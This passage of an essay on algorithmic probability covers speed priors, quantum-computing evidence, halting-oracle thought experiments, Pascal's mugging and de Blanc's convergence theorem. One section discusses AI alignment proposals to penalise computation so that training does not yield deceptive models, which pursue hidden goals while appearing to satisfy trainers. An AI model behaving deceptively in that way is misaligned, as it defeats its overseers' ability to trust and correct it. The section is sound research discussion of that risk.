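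Hangleiter thinks these experiments have already shown that quantum machines can outdo ordinary ones. When he asked colleagues informally, fewer than half agreed. One reason for doubt is noise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect machine and 0 is coin tossing, most of the large experiments scored between 0.0005 and 0.002. An ordinary computer only needs to match that score. At 0.002, this reduces the computation it needs by a factor of about 500, which lowers the penalty by 9 bits.

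IBM's two circuits are much less noisy, and they show how the evidence and the penalty change together. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, first ran a circuit on a chain of 70 qubits. The obvious penalty was 70 bits. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, then found a shortcut by working along the chain from one end to the other instead of following the computation through time. The largest table of numbers they needed had 2^35 entries, and computing the probability of one output string took roughly 2^47 steps. With 256 graphics processors, they took 37 minutes to do this for all 2,051 strings that IBM had published.

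The strings fitted quantum mechanics, with an estimated score of 0.35. Under the usual noise model, a string from a machine with that score provides on average about 0.08 bits of evidence against coin tossing, so the 2,051 strings provide roughly 150 bits. Even if we penalize the host separately for every string, the total penalty is less than 60 bits, so the evidence clearly outweighs it.

But the calculation that allowed researchers to weigh the evidence also showed that the world was easier to compute than it had seemed. IBM's team replaced the circuit with one on a ring of 64 qubits, which Manabe and colleagues consider too hard for their exact methods. Nobody can now calculate each string's probability under quantum mechanics, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio either.

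Martiel and colleagues estimate the quality of the new machine's output indirectly. They start with a circuit that has no T gates, the operations that make this kind of circuit hard to simulate. They can measure this circuit's fidelity, which is how close the machine's state is to the ideal one, and find that it is 0.38. They then add 314 T gates in places where they should not affect the error checks, and the results of the checks are statistically unchanged. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fidelity of the circuit with the added gates is at least 0.349. Tests with 5 and 75 added gates, where other checks are still possible, give results consistent with the method.

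### What a sceptic can still say

The IBM estimate assumes that the hardware runs the hard circuit as accurately as the easy one. Someone who expects the world to take little computation can reject this assumption and suppose that nature computes the easy circuit accurately but only approximates the hard one. Hangleiter compares the situation to tests of Bell's inequality in the late 1980s, when physicists were confident of the result but had not ruled out every loophole. The approximation view is possible, but it becomes less plausible as the tests that can be checked keep giving the right results. Better tests are hard to run because the known schemes that an ordinary computer can verify need resources comparable to those for factoring, according to Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?*

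A sceptic can also suspect another shortcut, a fast way to do these tasks on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers need exponential time for them, and the hardness argument for the IBM circuits rests on two unproved conjectures. Even if a quantum computer factored RSA-2048, there might be a fast ordinary method that nobody has found. If there were, the world would take little computation, but the quantum computer would still have worked, so Schmidhuber's prediction would have failed.

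Alternatively, quantum mechanics might break down only for larger machines. Leonid Levin, whose search method inspired the speed prior, objected that "we have never seen a physical law valid to over a dozen decimals", while quantum computing relies on far greater precision. *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing* replies that whatever replaces quantum mechanics might allow more powerful computers instead of weaker ones. Finding a machine whose state was far from what quantum mechanics predicts would also be a major discovery, even without a replacement theory.

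Palmer (2025), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, does offer a replacement. In his theory each qubit carries a limited amount of information, so the total grows in proportion to the number of qubits, while standard quantum mechanics needs an amount that doubles with each added qubit. Beyond some number of qubits, the total is too small and standard quantum mechanics should break down. Palmer puts this limit between about 200 and 400 qubits for present technologies and never above 1,000. He predicts that no quantum computer will factor a 2,048-bit RSA number. All experiments so far fall below the limit, but he thinks a test might be possible within five years. He attributes the limit to gravity, not to a host's limited computing resources, but his theory describes the kind of world that Schmidhuber's prediction requires.

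Defenders of the speed prior could take some comfort from this, but their prior does not clearly predict a breakdown at 100 qubits in the first place. Three things reduce the penalty:

- **The rest of the world may already cost more.** A speed prior charges for the total running time. Schmidhuber cites an estimate that a kilogram of matter can perform at most 10^51 operations a second, or about 2^169. If the host has to match that, an extra 2^100 steps make no noticeable difference. For all the matter in the visible universe since the Big Bang, the same estimate gives about 2^400 steps, so a machine would need some 400 qubits to matter.
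- **A breakdown has to be written into the program.** Suppose the cheap world follows quantum mechanics except in large quantum computers. Its program must state the exception. Under S_Kt the saving is worthwhile only if that takes fewer than n bits, and under S_Fast fewer than n/2, since length counts twice. For 100 qubits, the whole exception would have to fit into 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text.
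- **The host might be a quantum computer.** It could then run 100 qubits about as easily as we can. Anyone who gives this a probability of one in a thousand can never face a penalty of more than about 10 bits.

The last point is the most serious, because the prediction that large quantum computers will fail needs near certainty that the host is an ordinary computer, and nothing in the Great Programmer argument supports that. A machine that factored RSA-2048 would be strong evidence against an ordinary host with tightly limited computing resources, but much weaker evidence against the general idea that the world requires little computation from whatever runs it.

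### AIS, an agent with a speed prior

*The New AI* also proposes an agent called AIS, which is AIXI with M replaced by the speed prior S_Fast. Unlike AIXI's prior, S_Fast is computable, but AIS is still far from practical because approximating S_Fast can take exponential time and the agent must compare long sequences of possible actions.

AIS is claimed to make predictions that converge to the true probabilities, given the actions it has taken, if S_Fast dominates the true environment. This condition is demanding, since speed priors fail to dominate even the environment that prints 0s forever. The claim does cover worlds drawn from something like a speed prior, for example by a host that uses a somewhat inefficient program. AIS has a real guarantee for these worlds, but only because its designer has already accepted the resource postulate.

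AIS can accurately predict the results of the actions it takes and still choose bad actions. Suppose it can spend its savings on a very large quantum computer, but its prior makes success extremely improbable. It will keep the money and never see the result that could have changed its mind. A bad reference machine can trap AIXI in the same way, but for AIS a disputable assumption about physics would be enough.

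### Speed penalties and deceptive models

Some AI alignment researchers have proposed a speed penalty for a purpose that requires no belief about the universe. They worry that training could produce a deceptive model, one that does well in training by working out what its trainers want to see while it pursues some other goal. Unlike an honest model, which only has to do the task, a deceptive model also has to reason about how its trainers will judge it. Penalising computation during training, for example by penalising each step or the depth of the network, might eliminate this extra reasoning. This is a conjecture, and the form of the penalty matters. A penalty on the largest amount of computation used for any input would leave spare computation for scheming on easy inputs, so a penalty on the average looks safer.

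The main rebuttal is that the fastest model for a wide range of tasks may be one that has learned to search for a suitable program for each new task. A quick way to search is to try simple programs first and stop at one that works. The penalty then favours a fast search, but the program it finds may be slow, and it could be deceptive. A related sketched proof about the smallest circuits concludes that, for a certain class of tasks, if some deceptive model can solve one of them, one can construct a task whose smallest solution is deceptive. To keep the benefit of the penalty, trainers would have to make sure that the learned search also favours fast programs, and nobody has shown how to do that.

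## When evidence counts against a prior

Evidence counts against a prior if some alternative made the same evidence much more probable. It also matters whether that alternative was already among the prior's hypotheses. For example, an agent with a speed prior might watch a quantum computer factor a large number, an event to which its prior had given a probability of about 2^−110. That figure alone wouldn't show that the prior was wrong, because every long record of observations is improbable.

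### Improbable data that prove nothing

Any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin flips has a probability of 2^−100, but that low probability is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Arbital's *Strictly confused* explains that anyone who thought the coin was fair expected to see a sequence with exactly that probability.

We can check a hypothesis by comparing its actual loss with the loss we would expect if it were true. The loss is −log2 of the probability the hypothesis assigned to the record, so the hypothesis that a coin is fair has a loss of one bit per toss.

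| Record of 100 tosses | Loss of "fair coin" | Loss of "90 per cent heads" |
|---|---|---|
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 100 bits | 47 bits |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 100 bits | 174 bits |
| 100 heads | 100 bits | 15 bits |

Someone who believes that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time should expect to lose about 47 bits. If they lose 174 bits, something is wrong with that belief, even if no one has ever considered that the coin might be fair. Arbital's term for such a hypothesis is "strictly confused".

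The check can miss a bad hypothesis. "Fair coin" always passes, even after a hundred heads in a row, because it loses 100 bits on every record of 100 flips. One reader of Arbital's page also called the check "extra-Bayesian", because the expected loss depends on records that never occurred, whereas Bayes' rule uses only the observed record.

M can hardly fail this check either. Coin tossing is one of M's hypotheses and has a short description. If its weight is 2^−10, M's loss on any 1,000-bit record is at most 1,010 bits. M loses that much only on records that look random, and it gives those records a combined probability of at least roughly one in a thousand. An agent using M should therefore never be very surprised to see one.

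### A rival named in advance

A better test compares the hypothesis P with a rival Q. Suppose an observer decides to reject P as soon as the record is 1/δ times as probable under Q as under P. If P is true, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most δ. The proof is short:

1. List the records at which the ratio first reaches 1/δ. The observer stops at the first such record, so no record on the list is the beginning of another.
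2. For each record x on the list, P(x) is at most δ × Q(x).
3. Because none of these records is the beginning of another, their probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under P therefore add up to at most δ.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, implies that a true hypothesis has at most about one chance in a million of ever falling 20 bits behind a given rival, however long the observer keeps watching.

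The observer has to name the rival before seeing the data. After any hundred tosses, someone can propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order, which beats "fair coin" by 100 bits. To test many rivals at once, the observer can give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The weighted average is then a single rival named in advance. A weight of 2^−k subtracts k bits from a rival's lead. "Exactly this record" is one of 2^100 hypotheses of the same kind, so its weight is about 2^−100, which cancels its lead. "Always heads" might have a weight of 2^−10, so if the coin lands heads a hundred times, 90 bits of its lead remain.

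If the rival hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with less weight on those with longer descriptions, their weighted average is the universal prior M. So M can serve as a general-purpose rival for testing any other hypothesis.

Unlike traditional significance tests, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and then tails. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, a fair coin has a 1/32 chance of needing at least six tosses, which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the plan was to toss six times and count tails, the chance of getting at most one is 7/64, which is not significant. Under either plan, the probability of this exact sequence is 1/64 for a fair coin and 1/42 for a rival hypothesis that treats every bias as equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 to 1 in favour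 of the rival.

### The limit on evidence against M

Suppose M is the hypothesis under test. Dominance limits the evidence against M as well as M's total loss. If a rival in M's class has a k-bit description, the evidence favoring it over M can never exceed about k bits, however long the record. Sterkenburg proves more generally that if a hypothesis Q has weight w in a Bayesian mixture, the evidence favoring Q over the mixture never exceeds −log2 w bits.

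The limit exists because the mixture learns from the same evidence that counts against it. After the observations x, the probability of Q within the mixture is

w × Q(x)/M(x)

If a universal mixture M includes a predictor Q with prior weight w, Q's probability within M starts at w and doubles with each bit by which Q's total log loss falls below M's, but it cannot exceed 1. If w is 2^−100 and Q is now 99 bits ahead, M gives Q a probability of one half. An agent that switched from M to Q now could save at most one more bit from then on.

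A lead of 99 bits is still strong evidence that M's starting weights were badly suited to this environment. M would have done better on a reference machine with a shorter program for Q, but that matters only for forecasts already made. When the rival is in M's class, an agent gains almost nothing by concluding that the prior was wrong instead of updating as usual.

### Computable priors have no such limit

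Speed priors give slow environments less and less weight as their output gets longer, so a rival's lead over these priors can grow forever, even if the rival is a simple environment. For example, S_Kt gives a string of n zeros a weight of at most 1/n, so "0s forever" leads it by at least about 20 bits after a million zeros and 40 bits after a trillion. S_Kt may still predict the next zero well. Its loss comes largely from the weight it reserves for shorter outputs, so each doubling of the record adds one bit of evidence against the assumption that long computations are rare.

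Harder sequences separate the two priors much faster. A program can compute the adversarial sequence against S_Fast in exponential time. S_Fast gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most about 55 per cent, so it loses at least 0.86 bits per observation. If the program is 1,000 bits long, its lead over S_Fast after 10,000 observations is at least 8,600 bits, far more than the 1,000-bit penalty for its length.

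Putnam's diagonal argument extends this to every computable prior. For each one, we can construct a sequence on which the prior loses at least one bit per observation, while a hypothesis of fixed length predicts every observation. Reserving a weight of 2^−20 for M would limit the lead of any rival with a k-bit description to about k + 20 bits, but it would also make the prior incomputable. Any agent we could build may therefore encounter unlimited evidence favoring a short program over its prior.

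### The alien black box

M is protected only against rivals in its own class. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, described a case outside the class in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens offer to sell us halting oracles, black boxes that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer program can do this for every program. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no errors, so many people want to buy one. The AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale because it uses the universal prior, which gives zero probability to halting oracles existing. It attributes the sample's success to pure chance.

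Dai thinks people would be right to take the claim seriously, and that no stronger prior solves the problem. If we replaced ordinary Turing machines with machines that have a halting oracle, the new prior would give zero probability to devices that solve the halting problem for the new machines. Dai had earlier proposed measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in set theory, which covers far more than programs do. But a prior based on this measure excludes a device that can judge every statement of set theory, because set theory has no finite description of such a device.

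### The arguments from Tarski and Berry

The last example rests on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai uses it to argue against priors based on second-order logic, in which statements can be about properties and sets as well as individual things. If aliens claimed to have a device that recognises the true sentences of that logic, such a prior would give their claim a probability of zero, while a person would give it a small positive probability.

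Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment and rationality, first replied that a probability of zero may be correct. If the device could answer every question about the universe, including questions about itself, someone could ask whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be true. Dai answered that the device only has to judge the sentences of one particular logic, and that describing the universe containing it may require a richer language. Dai's answer seems right, because a halting oracle for ordinary programs is not itself an ordinary program, so asking it about ordinary programs creates no paradox.

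Yudkowsky's later objection is harder to answer. Dai wanted a method that gives some positive probability to a truth-recognising device for *any* formal language, but whatever collection of languages we choose, none of them can define truth for the whole collection. Dai agreed that the difficulty affects more than Solomonoff induction. Any prior we can define therefore leaves something out. This is a poor reason to replace M with another prior, but it also doesn't justify certainty that halting oracles don't exist.

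Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has thirteen words, yet it appears to define the number. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Dai takes any prior P over whole numbers and considers the smallest number whose probability under P is below some tiny threshold. This number has a short description, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give it more weight than P does.

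There are two obvious replies. The description mentions P, which may itself take a long time to describe, and nobody can use the description to calculate the number if P is incomputable. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether the argument could work from dominance alone, and Dai produced a version that does. With simpler numbers than Dai's, it goes as follows:

1. Let x_n be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 2^(−2^n). Such a number always exists, because P's probabilities add up to at most 1.
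2. Define a rival Q that gives x_n an extra probability of 2^−(n+1) for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These extras add up to one half. Q distributes the other half in proportion to P.
3. On x_n, Q leads P by more than 2^n − n − 1 bits. This grows without limit, so P does not dominate Q.

If we were given x_20, the lead would be more than a million bits. The lead can be as large as we like, so it can exceed the length of P's description, which is fixed.

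The reply about calculation still applies when P is M. Q is then outside M's class, and M assigns x_20 a probability below 2^(−2^20), so any program that prints x_20 must be at least about a million bits long. Dai asks how we can be sure that physics doesn't allow someone to build a device that finds x_20. We can't, but until such a device appears, the argument gives us no observation that M predicts badly. In a reply to Dai's 2005 message, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the related point that, for a finite mind, "uncomputable" amounts to "uncomputable with the resources I have".

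### Trusting answers one cannot generate

Yudkowsky defends M mainly by arguing that its hypotheses are ways of predicting and need not be models of whole universes. Anyone who reasons about an uncomputable universe with a computable brain follows some computable method, and M includes that method. The question is then whether a computable method can make good use of the black box.

A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a procedure for using the box to predict whether a program will halt. If the box indicates that the program never halts, the procedure assigns zero probability to its halting at each future step. Otherwise, it assigns each step a small positive probability. It then mixes these forecasts with those of a fallback method, in case the box is a fraud. A computer can follow this procedure without information about how the box works, so the procedure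 is among M's hypotheses, and M's cumulative log loss can exceed the procedure's by at most a fixed number of bits.

Suppose a computable agent starts with odds of 2^50 to 1 against relying on the box. It tests the box on programs that run for a day. Without the box, it could only guess which of them will stop, so each correct answer is one bit of evidence. The odds are even after 50 correct answers and a million to one in favour of the box after 70. The agent then relies on the box as confidently as the people in Dai's story do, although its prior has no hypothesis that generates the box's answers to every possible question.

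M hardly needs the box for these tests, because running a program for a day is a computation, and M includes hypotheses that carry it out.

### How well M predicts a halting oracle

Dai's fraud-protection AI also attributes the box's correct answers to pure chance. M does not support this verdict when the questions follow a fixed list. Put all programs in order and write down a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. No program can print the whole of this halting sequence. But the Latvian mathematician Jānis Bārzdiņš showed in 1968 that its first n bits contain very little information:

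1. Count how many of the first n programs halt. The count is at most n, so it takes only about log2 n bits to write down.
2. Run all n programs side by side until that many have halted.
3. None of the others will ever halt. Write down a 1 for each program that stopped and a 0 for each of the rest.

For the first million programs, the count of those that halt takes about 20 bits. The procedure also needs n, which can be rounded up to a power of two so that its exponent takes only about 9 more bits. If the instructions take 200 bits, a program of about 229 bits can produce the first million bits of the halting sequence. Since the weight M gives the sequence at least halves with every wrong prediction, M makes at most about 229 errors in a million answers, and at most about 240 in a billion.

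For each stretch of the sequence, some short program has been right so far, though no single program stays right forever. Each of these short programs can be pictured as predicting that another program halts only if it does so within some very long time limit. On the rare occasions when the box identifies a program that takes longer to halt, M shifts its weight to programs with a longer limit.

Pure chance would give the first million answers a probability of 2^−1,000,000, while M gives them at least about 2^−229. The answers can therefore favor the hypothesis of a perfect oracle over M by at most about 229 bits after a million answers, and by only 11 more after a billion. This advantage grows without limit, but so slowly that the box's answers do little to distinguish a true oracle from a good imitation.

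A comment in *from the weird math questions department* explains why it would be hard for people to expose a box that only imitates a halting oracle. They would need to find a program that they know halts but that the box has wrongly classified, and they may never find one if the box uses better methods than they do. However many tests it passes, the box might still be an ordinary computer with enormous resources, so people who become certain that it is a true oracle are going beyond their evidence.

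### Chaitin's Omega

M does much worse if each question depends on the previous answers. Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. Its binary digits are incompressible, meaning the shortest program for the first n digits is about n bits long.

Someone with a halting oracle could find the digits of Omega one at a time. They would first write a program that runs all programs in parallel, adds up the weights of those that halt, and stops if the total exceeds 1/2. The oracle's answer for this program gives the first digit. If the program halts, the next threshold is 3/4, and otherwise it is 1/4. Each further answer gives another digit.

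On a thousand questions about Omega, M loses about 1,000 bits, which is no better than guessing. On a thousand questions from a fixed list, it would lose at most about 217 bits. Bārzdiņš's method fails for Omega because it has to run all the programs side by side, and nobody can write the later programs until they have the earlier answers.

No computable predictor does better than M on the digits of Omega. Schubert's *Predictability and Randomness* shows that a sequence is random exactly when no effective method can predict it, under precise definitions of both terms. The hypothesis "these are the digits of Omega" would gain a full bit on M with each correct digit, but nobody can calculate more than a limited number of the digits, so the gain could not be measured beyond that point. Tests of quantum computers have the same problem when the circuits are too hard to simulate.

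*polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* describes a version in which the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand digits of Omega. Over the next few generations, people verify more and more of them. A commenter argues that Solomonoff induction would still give each further digit only a 50 per cent chance of being correct. That is a fair description of an agent reading the sheet for the first time, but it is wrong about an agent that has read the sheet and is now predicting the results of the checks. "Each result matches the sheet" is a very short program, so M would soon assign a high probability to the next check succeeding.

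### Good predictions and bad bets

Yudkowsky's defence relies on measuring predictors by their total loss in bits. Dai found that M can look much worse by other measures. Suppose a being with unlimited computing power runs M and always produces the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. M is then wrong every time, while even the rule "always predict 0" is right infinitely often.

Yudkowsky replied that M's forecasts would approach 50 per cent, and the arithmetic supports this. If coin tossing has a weight of 2^−10 in M, M can lose at most 10 bits more than a coin tosser, whatever its opponent does. M loses about 0.03 of those bits each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.5, so it can give the correct bit 0.49 or less at most 343 times. After that, M is still wrong every time, but it gives the wrong bit a probability of less than 0.51.

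An agent that must act on such forecasts may still lose. Yudkowsky asked for an example without a superintelligent opponent, and Dai proposed a betting game based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is roughly the largest number that a machine with n internal states can produce before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. The game's sequence consists of runs of 1s of lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each followed by a 0. In each round, a bet on 0 pays one unit if a 0 appears, and a bet on 1 always pays 2^−100 units.

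Someone who knows the rule should always bet on 1 after the first few runs, because the runs are so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than one unit. An agent that uses M bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^−100. This happens at every point with a short enough description, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one. No 0 appears at those points, and the agent misses the 0s that do appear because their positions take far more than 100 bits to describe.

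Each wasted bet costs only 2^−100 units, and these bets become extremely rare as the runs grow. Dai therefore offered a second sequence, in which the length of each run is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier runs. Every shorter length can be described in at most 100 bits, so, ignoring constant factors, an agent using M would bet on 0 in almost every round and never win.

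The person in this comparison knows the rule behind the sequence and M doesn't, but an agent that understood nothing would also beat M by following the trivial program "always bet on 1". The example refutes the claim that acting on M is nearly as good as any computable strategy in *every* environment. It is little evidence of how often such environments occur, because both of Dai's sequences were designed to exploit the weakness.

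Dai also points out that people can reason about probabilities they cannot calculate. Suppose someone thinks that a 0 has a probability of 1/BB(100) and that a correct bet on it pays BB(101). We may never know either number, but BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the expected payment exceeds one unit. A computable agent could prove that one option is better than another without computing the value of either. Demski suggested treating such a probability as incompletely specified, because we can prove some facts about it but not others. Dai admits that this leaves open what to do when no proof is available. A complete theory would need an account of uncertainty about mathematics.

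### Can a Bayesian agent realise that its prior is wrong?

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai used examples of this kind to argue that an agent programmed with a universal prior based on Turing machines could not realise that the prior was wrong. Some readers found the complaint hard to understand. The prior already determines how a Bayesian agent responds to every possible observation, so the agent has no other basis for rejecting it.

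Dai's defenders answered that a prior is wrong if it gives no weight to the truth. An agent cannot fix such a prior by adding the hypothesis "none of the above". To update on an observation, the agent has to know how probable the observation is under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't imply a probability. If the agent assigns it a definite forecast, such as even odds on every bit, it has only added one more ordinary hypothesis.

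Philosophers have had a similar argument about Bayesian agents in general. Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that such agents are certain in advance that they will converge on the truth, even when the sequences on which they would fail are topologically typical. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of bits. A set of sequences is typical in this sense if one player can always force the result into it. Someone who believes that a coin is fair gives probability 1 to the frequency of heads approaching one half, but the sequences in which it doesn't are typical, because a player can keep adding long blocks of heads.

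Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's standard has a worse consequence. An agent that gave probability zero to every topologically small set would have to be certain that the frequency of heads will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1, and no finite record could change its mind. They propose judging modesty by whether shared evidence can settle disagreements between rival opinions.

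By that standard, we can see a prior's failings only by comparing it with another prior. M never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind any given rival in its class. It can fall behind someone who believes in halting oracles without limit, but on a fixed list of questions this happens so slowly that it makes little practical difference. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an agent needs beliefs that go beyond its predictions. Yudkowsky eventually allowed that an agent reasoning in a richer logic might make better decisions in a world with halting oracles, even if it could not predict its observations any better.

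The people in Dai's story can think of a new hypothesis after seeing the evidence, an ability that doesn't depend on exotic physics. An agent with a computable prior could do something similar. It could keep a record of its losses, compare them with those of any rival hypothesis it later thinks of, and penalize each rival for the length of its description. If a rival were still 1,000 bits ahead after this penalty, the agent would have good reason to adopt it. But if the agent's prior had given that rival no weight, updating by Bayes' rule would never lead it to do so.

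## Priors too small for evidence to overcome

A hypothesis can have a prior probability above zero that is still too small for evidence to overcome. Nobody could ever collect 10^100 bits of evidence, so an agent that needs that much to accept a hypothesis will never accept it. Penalizing complexity alone hardly ever produces such small priors, because a hypothesis that someone can spell out in a book needs a program of only some millions of bits. They come mostly from attempts to solve Pascal's mugging, a decision problem that Yudkowsky named.

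### Stakes that outgrow probabilities

Blaise Pascal argued that an infinite reward is worth pursuing however improbable it is. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stakes are finite. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion 3s. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

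A few lines of code can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so a simplicity prior barely penalises a threat for involving a number that large. Even if the threat's probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give practically 3↑↑↑↑3.

Smaller numbers don't have this effect. If the mugger offered to save a googol lives (10^100), we could answer that a full description of the mugger's world takes more than 332 bits, which makes its probability less than 10^−100. The same answer to an offer of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol) would require a description of more than 10^100 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger offers a quintillion days of happiness. Yudkowsky thinks this is too little to cause the problem,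 since he would give a random stranger less than one chance in a quintillion of having such powers.

The prior for a world with N people must eventually fall as N grows, but it can fall unevenly. M gives 3↑↑↑3 far more weight than nearly all numbers of similar size because, unlike them, it has a short description.

Another common reply is that the mugger is just as likely to kill the people after getting the money, so the two possibilities cancel. But their probabilities would have to match to an enormous number of decimal places, and a threat is at least slight evidence of what the person making it will do.

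### De Blanc's theorem

An agent can have this problem without meeting a mugger. M's forecasts converge because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, but utilities have no such ceiling. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown function and cares about the numbers that come out. It has tested finitely many inputs. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results, and some computable formula sets a floor under these probabilities. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untested input k is undefined:

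1. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for k. Like the busy beaver numbers, B(n) overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. Turn each of these programs into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with every test so far, and for k it returns a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output.
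3. The floor guarantees each such hypothesis a probability of at least 1/q(n), where q is some computable function.
4. B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, so for infinitely many hypotheses the probability times the utility is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

More tests don't help, because step 2 works for any finite set of results. Bounded utilities always give convergent sums, so under this kind of prior a computable utility function has well-defined expectations exactly when it is bounded.

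De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI, which act repeatedly and value whole sequences of perceptions. If utility is computable and unbounded above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's Mugging* warns against reading this theorem as a proof that no agent with unbounded utility can be consistent. The theorem covers agents that value their perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than the family itself. An agent that values the world itself might escape the theorem, depending on its utility function. An agent could also escape it by having an uncomputable utility function, considering fewer hypotheses or bounding its utility.

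A speed prior also falls outside the theorem, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) noticed, because its weights have no computable positive lower bound. Whether the sums converge depends on what the agent values. Suppose it values the number of people a program simulates, and each person takes at least one step to simulate. A program that runs for t steps simulates at most t people and has a weight of 2^−|p|/t under S_Kt, so it contributes at most 2^−|p| expected lives. By Kraft's inequality, the total is at most one expected life. But suppose the agent values the number on a screen. A short program can print a 1 followed by n zeros in roughly n steps, so the time penalty divides its weight by only about n, while the value it contributes is 10^n.

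In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky considered penalising computation and asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" The penalty seemed to imply that the galaxies are probably tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies would.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty based on how few people can decide the fate of very many others. Suppose at most 100 people can each be decisive for any one person's fate. A world of P people then has at most 100 × P cases of one person deciding another's fate, so at most 100 × P/N people can each decide the fates of N others. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them.

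This leverage penalty cancels the growth of the stakes, so before any evidence, an offer to save a googolplex lives has about the same expected value as an offer to save a thousand. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a linear prior that bounds the agent's losses.

The agent still needs a penalty for complexity. If it gave every offer to save N lives a probability of 1/N, each N would contribute one expected life, and the sum over all N would be infinite. Multiplying each probability by 2^−K(N) reduces each contribution to 2^−K(N), and these contributions add up to at most 1.

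Yudkowsky wanted the penalty to describe a possible reality, not just fix the arithmetic. He imagines that every program's world exists, with a share of reality that halves for each extra bit of program, and that each world divides its share among its events. A commenter pointed out the resemblance to Levin search. If the events are the steps of a program p that runs for t steps, each step gets 2^−|p|/t, which is the weight S_Kt gives the whole program. But an agent whose experiences occur at m of the t steps must add up m of these shares. It should therefore expect to live in a world packed with observers like itself, such as an enormous computer full of simulations, but our universe looks almost empty.

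The penalty also misses some cases. Michael Vassar pointed out early on that the mugger could threaten pigs instead of people. Counting events instead of people deals with that, but another commenter found a harder case. A Matrix Lord, Yudkowsky's name for someone who runs our world as a simulation, runs a vast number of human civilisations one after another. In each, a few people are offered the chance to pay five dollars to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so receiving it isn't especially improbable, and the penalty hardly applies.

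Hanson replied in the same discussion that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to propose more scenarios that upset it.

### An agent that cannot notice

*Pascal's Muggle* describes an agent that has adopted the leverage penalty. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the agent refuses because it assigns a probability of about one in a googolplex to the offer being genuine. The mugger then tears open the sky and offers to rearrange the planets. The agent accepts that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but remains certain that the promise to save the lives is false.

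To reach even odds, the agent would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. A century of sensory data at a megabit per second is about 3 × 10^15 bits. Even if each bit had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, and so could supply up to 40 bits of evidence, the total would be only about 10^17 bits. Yudkowsky allows a much higher ceiling, a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), which is still far too low. The chance that the agent's neurons rearranged themselves at random and faked the whole experience is also greater than one in a googolplex.

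One commenter objected that an agent could assign the torn sky a probability of one in a googolplex if the mugger were lying, so that seeing it would be enough evidence that the mugger was honest. This is mathematically possible, but as another commenter replied, it requires far more trust in one's own eyes than is justified.

The same agent works at a physics institute, where a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent that future by destroying civilisation, which would give them enormous leverage, so the agent must reject the equations. It would prefer almost any rival theory without this consequence. For example, adding a clause that dark energy stops working when someone tries to compute with it might take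 a few hundred extra bits, which is tiny compared with the leverage penalty of roughly 10^100 bits.

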